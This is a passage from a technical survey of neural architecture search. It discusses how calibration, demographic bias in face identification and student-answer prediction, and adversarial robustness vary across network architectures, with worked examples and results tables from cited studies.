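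One number has to serve for all images, so the method can't fully correct a network that is overconfident on some and underconfident on others. A network with a large but uniform error can therefore end up better calibrated than one that started with a small, uneven error. The CIFAR-100 results of Guo and colleagues show how much the order can change:

| Network | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
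|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| DenseNet-40 | 10.37% | 1.18% |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | 12.67% | 0.96% |
| Wide ResNet-32 | 15.0% | 2.32% |
| ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |

LeNet-5, a small network designed in the 1990s, drops from first place to fourth. Of the ten pairs of networks, five keep their order and five reverse it, so the Kendall correlation between the two columns is zero.

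Five networks are too few to generalise from, but Tao and colleagues found nearly the same result across all 6,466 topology designs. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between ECE before and after scaling was close to zero. Results were similar on the other two datasets, among the 1,000 most accurate designs, and for the vision transformers.

Chance may account for some of this. Tao and colleagues set aside a fifth of the test images to fit the temperature, which leaves 8,000 on CIFAR-10, or an average of 16 for each of the 500 bins. If a perfectly calibrated network gives all 16 images in a bin a confidence of 0.9, it would have to classify 14.4 of them correctly to show no gap between confidence and accuracy. That is impossible, so the gap adds to its ECE even though the network is perfectly calibrated.

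The ECE due to chance grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins. Going from 15 bins to 100 should multiply it by about 2.6, and going to 500 by about 5.8. Tao and colleagues found that ECE after scaling doubled at 100 bins and rose fivefold at 500, while ECE before scaling changed much less. After scaling, the rankings of designs by ECE at 100 bins and at 500 bins were barely correlated. Much of the ECE that remains after scaling may therefore be noise, and the scaled designs may be about equally well calibrated.

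ECE before temperature scaling is a poor target for a search, whether scaling changes the ranking of the designs or leaves them nearly equal. It mostly measures error that can be removed by fitting one number, and a search already has the held-out images needed to fit that number. A better target would be the error that remains after scaling, measured on enough images to distinguish it from chance.

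### Searching for accuracy and calibration together

The design with the lowest ECE may be very inaccurate, so Tao and colleagues introduced a combined measure, the harmonic calibration score:

$$\mathrm{HCS}_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta)\,\mathrm{Acc}\,(1-\mathrm{ECE})}{\beta\,\mathrm{Acc}+(1-\mathrm{ECE})}$$

Here Acc is accuracy, and a larger β gives more weight to calibration. With β = 1, the score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and 1 − ECE, so a network with 93.91% accuracy and an ECE of 4.20% scores 94.84%. An ordinary average would be almost the same because 93.91% and 95.80% are so close. For good designs, lowering ECE by one point raises the score about as much as raising accuracy by β points.

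Tao and colleagues ran three search methods on CIFAR-10, first maximising accuracy and then the combined score with several values of β:

| Method | Search maximises | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Accuracy | 93.91% | 4.20% |
| Evolution | HCS, β = 3 | 93.62% | 3.90% |
| Local search | Accuracy | 94.01% | 4.25% |
| Local search | HCS, β = 3 | 93.57% | 3.91% |
| Random search | Accuracy | 93.52% | 4.15% |
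| Random search | HCS, β = 3 | 93.55% | 4.23% |

Evolution and local search reduced ECE by about 0.3 points but lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points, while random search brought no improvement. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 4.6% to 0.83%, more than ten times the reduction from the search, with no loss of accuracy.

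When the three methods maximised accuracy, the more accurate results had slightly higher ECEs. The differences are about a tenth of a point and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that calibration keeps improving with accuracy at the top of the ranking.

Tao and colleagues also found that the 20 designs with the highest combined score at β = 1 mostly had convolutions on three of the cell's edges, and all had a skip connection on a fourth. The paper presents these as features of well-calibrated networks, but accuracy makes up half of the score, so they may just be features of accurate ones. The designs that Wu and colleagues found most robust after adversarial training are very similar.

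### Are larger networks worse calibrated?

Guo and colleagues made the best-known claim about architecture and calibration, that larger networks are worse calibrated. They trained ResNets of different depths and widths on CIFAR-100 and found that ECE grew substantially with both. They argue that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. A larger network can raise its confidence further, and the extra confidence carries over to test images, some of which it still misclassifies.

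In the size space, wider networks were worse calibrated on the hardest dataset, ImageNet-16-120. When Tao and colleagues compared networks with the same width in every layer, ECE rose from about 3% at 8 channels to about 8% at 64. On CIFAR-10, width made only a modest difference, and over the whole size space ECE first rose with size and then fell. Tao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies suffered from survivorship bias, because researchers rarely examine small networks that perform badly.

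The difference between datasets fits Guo and colleagues' explanation. Even good designs get about half the test images wrong on ImageNet-16-120, so the confidence they gain by fitting the training images is often misplaced. On CIFAR-10, good designs get about 94% right, so high confidence is usually justified.

Calibration depends on training as well as network size. Guo and colleagues found that increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a 110-layer ResNet kept improving calibration well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. A training recipe tuned for accuracy would therefore use too little weight decay for the best calibration, whatever the architecture.

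### Are newer networks better calibrated?

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* measured 180 ImageNet models from 16 families and found that several of the newest were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. The best calibrated models included vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't rely on convolutions. The newest designs kept their advantage after temperature scaling, which also made the differences between families clearer. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but had somewhat higher ECE, in line with Guo and colleagues.

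The study argues that neither size nor the amount of pretraining (training on a large general collection before the main task) can explain these differences. BiT, a ResNet-based family, didn't match the vision transformers' combination of accuracy and calibration at any size, and more pretraining data didn't help. For one BiT model, ECE after scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% after pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images.

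That leaves architecture as a possible explanation, and the study tentatively suggests that avoiding convolutions may help calibration. However, the model families also differed in other parts of their training, so elimination alone doesn't show that architecture is responsible.

More recent models complicate the trend. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer ImageNet models with three older ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reversed the order, reducing ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the transformer. Selecting on uncorrected ECE would therefore have favoured the transformer, even though it was the less well calibrated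 of the two after correction.

The advantage of vision transformers also did not extend to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four networks on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retina images. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers.

Other recent work questions what a network's confidence should match. Suppose 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. The dataset will probably label it "cat", and a network that is certain of that answer counts as correct. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) calls temperature scaling simple and effective, but notes that standard methods assume each input has a single correct label. Its method adjusts confidence to match the spread of people's answers, without retraining the network. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026)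 likewise argues that temperature scaling falls short when the target is the distribution of human labels. On this view, a network can have a low ECE after scaling and still be too certain about ambiguous images.

### When the images change

The best reason to care about a network's calibration before correction is that a temperature fitted on images like the training data may be wrong for blurred or unusual ones. The user may have no labelled examples of those images to fit a new temperature.

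Degraded images usually lower a network's accuracy more than its confidence. This worsens the calibration of an overconfident network but can improve that of an underconfident one. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. If blur lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 67%, the gap between the two shrinks from nine points to three.

Hekler and colleagues found that ECE on ImageNet-V2, a freshly collected test set, was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on ordinary ImageNet for their newer models and 1.6 to 5.1 points higher for the older ones. The newer models are initially underconfident, which keeps their calibration from worsening on shifted data. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence and can therefore make calibration under shift worse. For EVA, one of the newer transformers, scaling raised ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest severity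 of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest. ResNet and the older vision transformer still benefited from scaling on both of the newly collected test sets.

Hekler and colleagues infer that the choice of architecture may matter more than correcting calibration when images change, but their medical results point to training instead. They fine-tuned two of the newer models, ConvNeXt and BEiT, on skin images, and both became worse calibrated as corruption increased, just like the older networks. They attribute the newer models' earlier protection against this to extensive pretraining on similar images. A comparison of six ready-trained models can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

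### Searches that target uncertainty

Few searches have targeted calibration or uncertainty directly. Tao and colleagues described their 2023 study as the first to examine calibration within architecture search. Two methods from 2020 had related goals and used ensembles of networks.

Averaging the predictions of several networks can correct overconfidence when the networks disagree. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 95% and another gives "dog" 95%, the average is about 50% for each. The usual approach, a deep ensemble, trains one architecture several times from different random starting weights. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (Zaidi, Zela and colleagues, 2020) used different architectures to get more disagreement.

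The method trains a pool of 400 networks for each CIFAR dataset, with designs chosen at random or by evolution. It then builds the ensemble one network at a time, adding the one that most reduces the ensemble's cross-entropy loss on validation images, so the search never optimises ECE directly.

In one comparison of 30-member ensembles, Zaidi and colleagues found that disagreement between members was 94.6% of their average error in the ensemble with varied architectures and 76.7% in a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, varied ensembles had up to 40% lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the baselines. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, ECE was about the same for all methods. The comparisons leave out temperature scaling, a simple correction that might remove some of the 40% difference.

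Part of the advantage on corrupted images comes from how Zaidi and colleagues selected the ensembles. When they expected corrupted test images, they chose the members using validation images with other kinds of corruption. These are the CIFAR-10 errors of three-network ensembles from NAS-Bench-201:

| Ensemble | Ordinary images | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate design, not selected on corrupted images | 7.2% | 46.3% |
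| One design, selected on corrupted images for the second column | 7.8% | 37.1% |
| Varied designs, selected on corrupted images for the second column | 7.6% | 33.0% |

Choosing a single design by its performance on corrupted images accounts for about nine of the 13 points gained in the last column, and varying the designs adds about four. Zaidi and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for ECE, but selection could affect it too.

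Varying the designs itself seems to help. On Tiny ImageNet, Zaidi and colleagues also trained many copies of one design and picked the best combination, but ensembles of varied designs still had lower loss with the same budget of 400 networks. The drawback is the compute required, about 267 GPU hours for each CIFAR dataset. Using a supernet to choose the pool took much less compute but gave worse ensembles.

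Ardywibowo, Boluki and colleagues (2020), in *NADS*, searched for networks that recognise unfamiliar inputs. Their networks estimate how probable an image is instead of classifying it, and a low estimate should mark the image as unfamiliar. Such networks sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones, so the search looks for a whole distribution of architectures whose estimates agree on familiar images. It maximises

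$$\mathrm{WAIC}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}[\ell(\alpha)]-\mathrm{Var}_{\alpha}[\ell(\alpha)]$$

where $\ell(\alpha)$ is the average log-probability that a network with architecture $\alpha$ gives the training images. The first term rewards high probabilities for these images, and the second penalises differences between architectures. Ardywibowo and colleagues report an improvement in detection accuracy of up to 57% over earlier methods across 15 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Detecting an unfamiliar image is a different task from calibration, though, and a system that does it well may still attach the wrong confidence to its answers on familiar ones.

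## How much does demographic bias differ between equally accurate architectures?

A face identification network's accuracy poorly predicts how equally it treats men and women. But the most accurate architectures seem to differ little in bias, and some of the larger differences among less accurate ones may come from training settings or chance. In a very different task, predicting students' answers, an audit found almost identical bias in three architectures of similar accuracy.

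### Rank disparity

Face identification compares a photograph of a person with a gallery of photographs of known people. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the system picks the gallery photograph whose numbers are closest to those of the new one. Identification is harder than verification, which only has to decide whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's face.

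Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, gave each test photograph a rank, the number of photographs of other people that lie closer to it than the right person does. A rank of zero means that the network identified the person correctly. Rank disparity is the gap between the average ranks of two groups, here men ($D_m$) and women ($D_f$):

$$\text{rank disparity}=\left|\frac{1}{|D_m|}\sum_{x\in D_m}\mathrm{rank}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\mathrm{rank}(x)\right|$$

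Suppose a test has four photographs of men, with ranks 0, 0, 0 and 2, and four of women, with ranks 0, 0, 0 and 10. The averages are 0.5 and 2.5, so the rank disparity is 2. The network misidentifies one photograph in four in both groups, so their error rates are equal. Rank disparity also reflects how badly the network fails, so a single very poor match can dominate it.

### 355 training runs

Dooley and colleagues trained 29 architectures, ranging from old convolutional networks such as VGG to vision transformers. Three of them (EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and FBNetV3) came at least partly from architecture search. Each architecture went through 9 to 13 combinations of settings, for a total of 355 training runs. The combinations differed in three ways:

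- the head, which is the final layer and loss function that teach the network to separate people (ArcFace, CosFace or MagFace);
- the optimiser (SGD, AdamW or the network's usual one);
- the learning rate.

The training images came from CelebA (over 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities) and VGGFace2 (3.1 million photographs of 9,131 people). Dooley and colleagues used subsets balanced by gender, so a shortage of women in the training data can't explain a gap.

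Among networks with an error below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. If these are ordinary linear correlations, error accounts for about 1% of the variation in rank disparity on CelebA and 8% on VGGFace2. Choosing a network from this whole group by accuracy would therefore do little to select a fair one.

Among the most accurate networks, which are the ones people would choose, the relationship between error and rank disparity differed between the two datasets. On VGGFace2, ten networks had errors below 5%, and the networks with low error also had low rank disparity. On CelebA, only three had errors below 5%, and low error was not associated with low rank disparity.

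Dooley and colleagues note that DPN, a convolutional network, had the lowest error on both datasets and was Pareto-optimal on both. Its Pareto-optimality is not evidence about its fairness, because the network with the lowest error is always Pareto-optimal unless another ties with it. None of the three designs found by architecture search is on their list of Pareto-optimal architectures, but three are too few to judge the method by.

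### Absolute and relative gaps

Some of the agreement on VGGFace2 follows from how rank disparity is defined. A network that makes no mistakes has a rank of zero for every photograph, so its rank disparity is also zero. As error approaches zero, the largest possible disparity shrinks, even if most of the remaining mistakes affect one group.

A relative measure avoids this problem. Dooley and colleagues also report an error ratio, $|1-E_m/E_f|$, where $E_m$ and $E_f$ are the error rates on men and women. For DPN on VGGFace2, the ratio is 0.65 and the overall error is 3.98%. If the test images are half men and half women, this implies an error of about 5.9% on women and 2.1% on men. (If men had the higher error, the gap in accuracy would be smaller than the one reported.) The same calculation for two other leading networks gives:

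| Network | Overall error | Implied error on women | Implied error on men | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPN | 3.98% | 5.9% | 2.1% | 0.27 |
| ReXNet | 4.09% | 5.8% | 2.3% | 0.27 |
| Swin | 5.47% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 0.38 |

DPN and ReXNet are almost equally accurate and have the same rank disparity. The paper lists DPN's error as 3.56% alongside its rank disparity. Swin, a vision transformer, has a higher rank disparity, but it also makes more mistakes on both men and women. The relative gap is similar for all three networks, which make errors 2.5 to 2.9 times as often on women as on men. These networks were among the best on both error and rank disparity, so architectures in general probably differ more than these three do.

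*A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues, 2022) compared MobileFaceNet, a small network designed for faces, with two ResNets on CelebA. MobileFaceNet was more accurate on both men and women, and the gap in accuracy between them was smaller. But the ratio of errors on women to errors on men was similar for all the networks.

### Is the bias inherent to the architecture?

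Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent to the architecture, which goes further than their evidence because the head, optimiser and learning rate also varied. The fairest settings also differed between architectures. On CelebA, Xception65 was Pareto-optimal with the ArcFace head and either optimiser, while Inception-ResNet was Pareto-optimal with the other two heads and SGD. At least part of the variation in bias therefore comes from the combination of architecture and training, and the two correlations don't measure how large that part is.

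Some of the measured difference is also due to chance. When Dooley and colleagues retrained the best networks with three random seeds, the results for some of them, including VoVNet and DenseNet, had very large standard errors. If other networks vary as much, a difference between two single runs in the main audit may disappear when the networks are retrained.

Rank disparity may be especially prone to such variation because a few extreme ranks can move the average. One baseline network on CelebA had an error of 11.3% and a rank disparity of 4.6. Even if all its errors fell on one gender, giving that gender an error of 22.6%, its misidentified photographs would need an average rank of at least 4.6/0.226, or about 20, to produce that disparity.

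A network's size doesn't seem to explain its bias. Dooley and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of parameters and any of their five fairness measures. They take this as a sign that bias depends on the architecture and the features it learns, but the result is equally compatible with training settings or chance playing a large role.

They also compared only groups defined by perceived gender, as recorded in the datasets' labels. An architecture that performs equally well on men and women may still do worse on people with darker skin or on older people.

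### Untrained networks and training data

Dooley and colleagues also cite a study in which Cherepanova and colleagues tested two untrained networks, using ten random initializations. Both networks identified men more accurately than women on a test set with equal numbers of each. This bias can't have come from training data, so Dooley and colleagues infer that it comes from the architecture.

The test photographs are another possible source of the bias. If two photographs of the same man tend to look more alike than two photographs of the same woman, perhaps because men's hairstyles vary less, almost any method of comparing images would match men more easily. Comparing raw pixels without a network would be a simple way to check this. Cherepanova and colleagues concluded only that bias has sources other than the imbalances they studied, and they didn't attribute the result to architecture.

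Their other experiments show how much training data matters. They trained MobileFaceNet and the two ResNets on different mixtures of men and women, keeping the total number of images constant. The accuracy gap closed for every network when about 90% of the people in the training set were women. Architecture still had some influence, since adding women to the training data helped the ResNets less than adding men did, while MobileFaceNet responded about equally to both.

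Leaving a group out of the training data does much more damage. In *Frequency Matters* (2025), a face verification network was 92.92% accurate on pairs of African faces when trained on four ethnic groups, but 80.25% accurate when African faces were left out of its training data. Balanced data doesn't remove all bias either, as *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) confirmed experimentally.

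### Other tasks with faces and people

The fairest architecture seems to depend on the task. For recognising facial expressions, *Faces of Fairness* (2025) reports the largest disparities for a vision transformer and the smallest for ResNet and XceptionNet. But for detecting spoofed faces, such as a photograph held up to a camera, *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) reports a smaller gap between African and East Asian people for the transformer DeiT-S (0.13%) than earlier work found with older methods (0.75%).

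DeiT-S was pretrained on a large general image collection. When the researchers trained a smaller transformer from scratch, its error was 3.3 times as high for one ethnic group as for another, and its training was unstable. They think the advantage of DeiT-S probably comes from its architecture and pretraining together.

In *MoENAS*, Mecharbat, Marchisio and colleagues (2025) audited 12 small networks designed for phones and similar devices before searching for fairer ones. They trained the networks to decide whether an image contains a person, using part of COCO, a general image collection. They then tested them on FACET, which has about 32,000 images with labels for ten levels of skin tone. The 12 networks averaged 85.0% accuracy for people with the lightest skin and 70.9% for those with the darkest.

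This gap is an average, so it shows that the problem is common but not how much architectures differ. Mecharbat and colleagues found that networks of similar size but different architecture had different fairness scores. Within a family, larger networks were usually more accurate but performed less evenly across skin tones. The lack of correlation with size among the face networks is consistent with this, because a trend within families can disappear when very different families are pooled.

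The comparison has two weaknesses. Every image in a skin-tone group contains a person, so accuracy is the share of people that the network detects. A network that outputs "person" more often would score higher in every group and might look fairer without being any better at recognising people. Mecharbat and colleagues also measure fairness by comparing each group with the one that has the fewest images, whose accuracy is therefore the least certain.

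Part of the gap may also come from how well the networks handle dark images, since poor lighting may make people with dark skin harder to see. The networks were up to 15% less accurate in some lighting conditions than in others.

### Predicting students' answers

The most careful comparison of architectures comes from education. Knowledge tracing predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and teaching software uses the prediction to decide what the student should practise. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited four knowledge-tracing architectures on 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions from Eedi, a British learning platform. They compared students eligible for free school meals or similar support, a common sign of poverty, with other students.

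They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their measure of bias, ABROCA, is the area between the curves of two groups:

$$\mathrm{ABROCA}=\int_0^1\big|R_a(t)-R_b(t)\big|\,dt$$

Here $R_a(t)$ is the share of group $a$'s correct answers that the model predicts correctly when it also mistakes a share $t$ of that group's wrong answers for correct ones. Subtracting one group's AUC from the other's could hide a difference if the curves cross, because the positive and negative parts would cancel. These are the results:

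| Architecture | Main mechanism | AUC | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | recurrent network | 0.765 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | separate memory | 0.757 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | attention | 0.757 | 0.018 |
| AKT | attention, question difficulty | 0.807 | 0.023 |
| AKT without question difficulty | attention | 0.766 | 0.018 |

DKT, DKVMN and SAKT work in quite different ways, yet they have similar accuracy and the same bias, measured by ABROCA, to three decimal places. AKT is the most accurate and the most biased. Retraining AKT and DKT with three seeds each changed their ABROCA by no more than 0.0006, so the difference of 0.005 between them is unlikely to be due to chance in training.

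The last row shows an ablation, an experiment that removes one component, in this case the difficulty value that AKT learns for each question. The other three models use only the skill that the question tests. Without the difficulty values, AKT lost both its extra accuracy and its extra bias. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of whole architectures, because everything else about AKT stayed the same. However, the values give AKT extra information about each question, so the result may reflect the information a model has more than how its layers connect.

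Dang and colleagues write that AKT's accuracy comes partly to the detriment of disadvantaged students, though predictions for these students probably improved too, by less than for other students. Overall AUC rose by more than four points, while the AUC gap between the two groups grew from 1.8 points to 2.3.

On a smaller dataset from the Open University, all four architectures had an AUC of about 0.84, and ABROCA between men and women ranged from 0.015 to 0.019. Retraining changed ABROCA by up to 0.0034, nearly as much as it varied between architectures, so the audit can't show that any of the four was fairer.

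The choice of pass mark mattered more. When a score of 70 or more counted as correct, all four models had a statistically significant gender bias before correction for the number of tests, but none did when the pass mark was 60. With the official pass mark of 40, the bias was significant again and about twice as large as with 70.

Two standard methods of reducing bias during training hardly helped. One gave more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and answer, and the other penalised the model for learning features that revealed the student's group. ABROCA changed by more than 0.0015 in only one case, and in that case AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711.

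### How NIST and ISO measure demographic differences

Two bodies set much of the practice for testing face recognition, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, the institute prefers "demographic differential" to "bias", which has too many meanings. It measures two kinds of error separately:

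- a false negative, when the system fails to find a person who is in the gallery;
- a false positive, when it matches someone who isn't in the gallery to someone who is.

Both depend on a threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. NIST uses one threshold for everyone, because a deployed system usually can't adjust it to the person in the photograph.

ISO (2024) published a standard for these comparisons, ISO/IEC 19795-10. For more than two groups, it sets out two summary measures. One divides the highest group error rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. In the form that Linghu and colleagues use, for $n$ groups with error rates $e_1$ to $e_n$ and mean $\bar e$, it is

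$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|e_i-e_j|}{2n^2\,\bar e}$$

If three groups have an error rate of 1% and a fourth has 5%, the Gini coefficient is 0.5 and the highest rate is 3.3 times the geometric mean. Both measures are relative, so neither changes if every error rate halves. Rank disparity, which isn't listed in the standard's table of contents, would halve if every rank halved. A more accurate network can therefore look fairer on rank disparity even if its errors are just as unevenly distributed across groups.

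Rank disparity also leaves out false positives, because it is measured only on people with a photograph in the gallery. NIST considers rank-based scores suitable for investigations in which a person reviews the closest matches. It recommends threshold-based scores for automated uses such as boarding an aircraft.

Demographic gaps in false-positive rates can differ greatly between algorithms. NIST highlights results in which women born in East Asia had about 200 times the false-positive rate of women born in Eastern Europe, and others in which no group had more than three times the rate of the Eastern European women. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian as Eastern European women, which creates more chances for a false match but explains little of a 200-fold difference. Since the algorithms come from different developers, they probably differ in training data as well as architecture.

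NIST's 2019 tests found that the most accurate algorithms had very small differences between demographic groups, but that the differences varied widely overall, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. This resembles the VGGFace2 result. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false negatives largely to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. False positives differ between groups even when the photographs are good, which the report says can happen when a group is underrepresented in the training data. The ISO standard gives no guidance on finding the causes of a difference.

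Linghu and colleagues report NIST's view that no existing measure covers every aspect of fairness. They also note that most research papers still choose a separate threshold for each group, which makes systems look fairer than they would be in use. Equal rates across groups can also hide differences between individuals, so *MixFairFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also measures how much the false-positive rate varies from person to person. The ISO standard is due to change. Work on the new version started on 20 January 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, the project page of the German standards body DIN.

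## How can robustness be made part of the search objective?

Researchers have built robustness into architecture search in three main ways. They score each candidate under attack, they penalise designs whose output changes a lot when the image changes a little, or they treat accuracy and robustness as two separate objectives. Attacking thousands of candidates takes a lot of compute, so some methods replace the attack with something cheaper. The approaches also differ in the attacks they prepare a network for:

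| Approach | What it measures | Attack it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring under attack | accuracy on attacked images | the attack used for scoring, usually FGSM or PGD at 8/255 | training and attacking every candidate |
| Penalty on sensitivity | how far a small change in the image can move the output or the loss | no particular attack, but often only small changes | extra gradients or bounds at each step |
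| Two objectives | performance on clean and on attacked images, separately | the attack used for the second objective | an attack at each step or on each candidate |
| Cheaper substitutes | response to noise, or a predicted score | none, or a weak one | little more than an ordinary search |

### Scoring candidates under attack

An early example is a reinforcement-learning search by Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. A controller proposes a cell, the system trains the resulting network briefly, and the controller's reward is the network's accuracy on validation images altered by FGSM:

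$$R(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f_a(x_i')=y_i\big]$$

Here $f_a$ is the trained network with architecture $a$, $x_i'$ is the altered version of image $x_i$, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The limit was ε = 8/255.

Cubuk and colleagues ran two such searches on CIFAR-10. Each candidate trained for ten epochs on 25,000 images, and half the images in every batch were adversarial. The first search made these adversarial images with a single-step attack and the second used PGD, but both rewarded accuracy under FGSM. Combining single-step training with an FGSM reward is risky, because Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against a single-step attack could have no resistance to PGD.

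The first search trained 9,360 candidates on a total of about 2.3 billion images, the same number as in 520 full training runs of the final network, although the candidates were smaller.

Across these candidates, FGSM accuracy correlated strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with the number of parameters. Among candidates with more than 85% clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy ranged over 22 points, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. This spread is modest, but a search that tries thousands of designs can exploit it, since a design three standard deviations above the average gains about eight points. The selected cell was longer and narrower than cells found by searching for accuracy, which fits Pang and colleagues' finding that deeper cells were harder to attack.

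Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, avoided training each candidate separately by adversarially training one supernet. For every batch of images, their method switches off a random set of operations, attacks the sub-network that remains with seven steps of PGD, and updates its weights on the altered images:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(w_a,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

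Here $a$ is the random sub-network and $w_a$ is the set of supernet weights it uses. Each of the cell's 14 connections can carry a 3×3 convolution, a skip connection, both or neither, which gives 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, possible cells.

Guo and colleagues then sampled 1,000 sub-networks, trained each for three more epochs on attacked images and measured its accuracy under PGD. The average was 50.3%, but many designs fell far below it. To find out what the robust designs had in common, they fitted a linear classifier to the 300 best and 300 worst, predicting a design's group from its list of operations. It correctly classified 98.7% of the designs it was fitted to. Almost all its weights were positive, so adding nearly any operation made a design more likely to belong to the robust group.

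The RobNet team concluded that dense connections improve robustness and used this pattern to design the RobNet family of networks. The 98.7% figure overstates how predictable robustness is, because it leaves out the middle 400 designs and was measured on the same designs that the team used for fitting. Density is also hard to separate from size, since a cell with more operations usually has more convolutions and therefore more weights.

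Comparing cells within size groups is more informative. Among small and medium cells, robust accuracy rose with the share of convolutions placed between successive nodes rather than on connections that skip a node. Jung and colleagues' most robust designs also had one convolution following another. These comparisons provide little evidence about whether extra skip connections help at a given size.

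All of this relies on the supernet to rank designs correctly. Guo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ranking designs by their accuracy in a supernet gives largely the same order as training them separately, but they didn't retrain the 1,000 designs to check. Dong and Yang's tests showed that the two rankings don't always agree.

### Why a small Jacobian limits the change in output

Instead of running an attack, a search can measure how sensitive a network is to its input. A network turns an image $x$ into a list of scores $f(x)$, one for each class. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each score changes with each pixel value, so on CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. For a small change $\delta$, the new scores are approximately $f(x)+J\delta$. Each score changes by at most the length of its row times the length of $\delta$. Adding up the squares over all rows gives

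$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\;\lesssim\;\|J\|_F\,\|\delta\|$$

The length $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the same calculation applied to all the entries of the table $J$.

Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change of length about 1.74. If the Jacobian's norm is 0.5, the list of scores moves by at most 0.87, and the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2 times that, or 1.23. The change therefore can't overturn an answer that leads by 1.5, provided the approximation holds.

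How far one score leads another matters as much as the Jacobian. Cubuk and colleagues used the same approximation to estimate the smallest ε that fools a network on a given image, dividing this lead by the rate at which the attack reduces it. On handwritten digits, the estimate was most accurate for images that needed only a small change.

A smaller Jacobian doesn't always make a network more robust. Dividing every score by two halves the Jacobian, but it also halves the gaps between scores, so the network is just as easy to fool. A network that gives every image the same scores has a Jacobian of zero but is useless. A search therefore has to combine a penalty on the Jacobian with a loss that rewards scoring the correct class well above the others.

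The approximation also ignores curvature. Adding the next term for the loss gives

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and the Hessian $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes. If $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the last term is at most $\tfrac12\nu\|\delta\|^2$. Raising ε from 1/255 to 8/255 makes the limit on the linear term 8 times as large and the limit on the curvature term 64 times as large. Curvature can therefore matter much more at the usual test limit than the Jacobian alone would suggest.

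### Adding a penalty to DARTS

DARTS adjusts its architecture numbers $\alpha$ by gradient descent, so any measure of sensitivity that has a gradient can go straight into its objective:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)+\lambda\,\Omega(\alpha)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) describes three methods, RACL, DSRNA and AdvRush, as versions of this formula with different penalties.

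*Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents RACL, which limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, an input change of length $\|\delta\|$ can raise the loss by at most $\Lambda\|\delta\|$. Unlike the Jacobian at one image, this limit covers every image and changes of any size.

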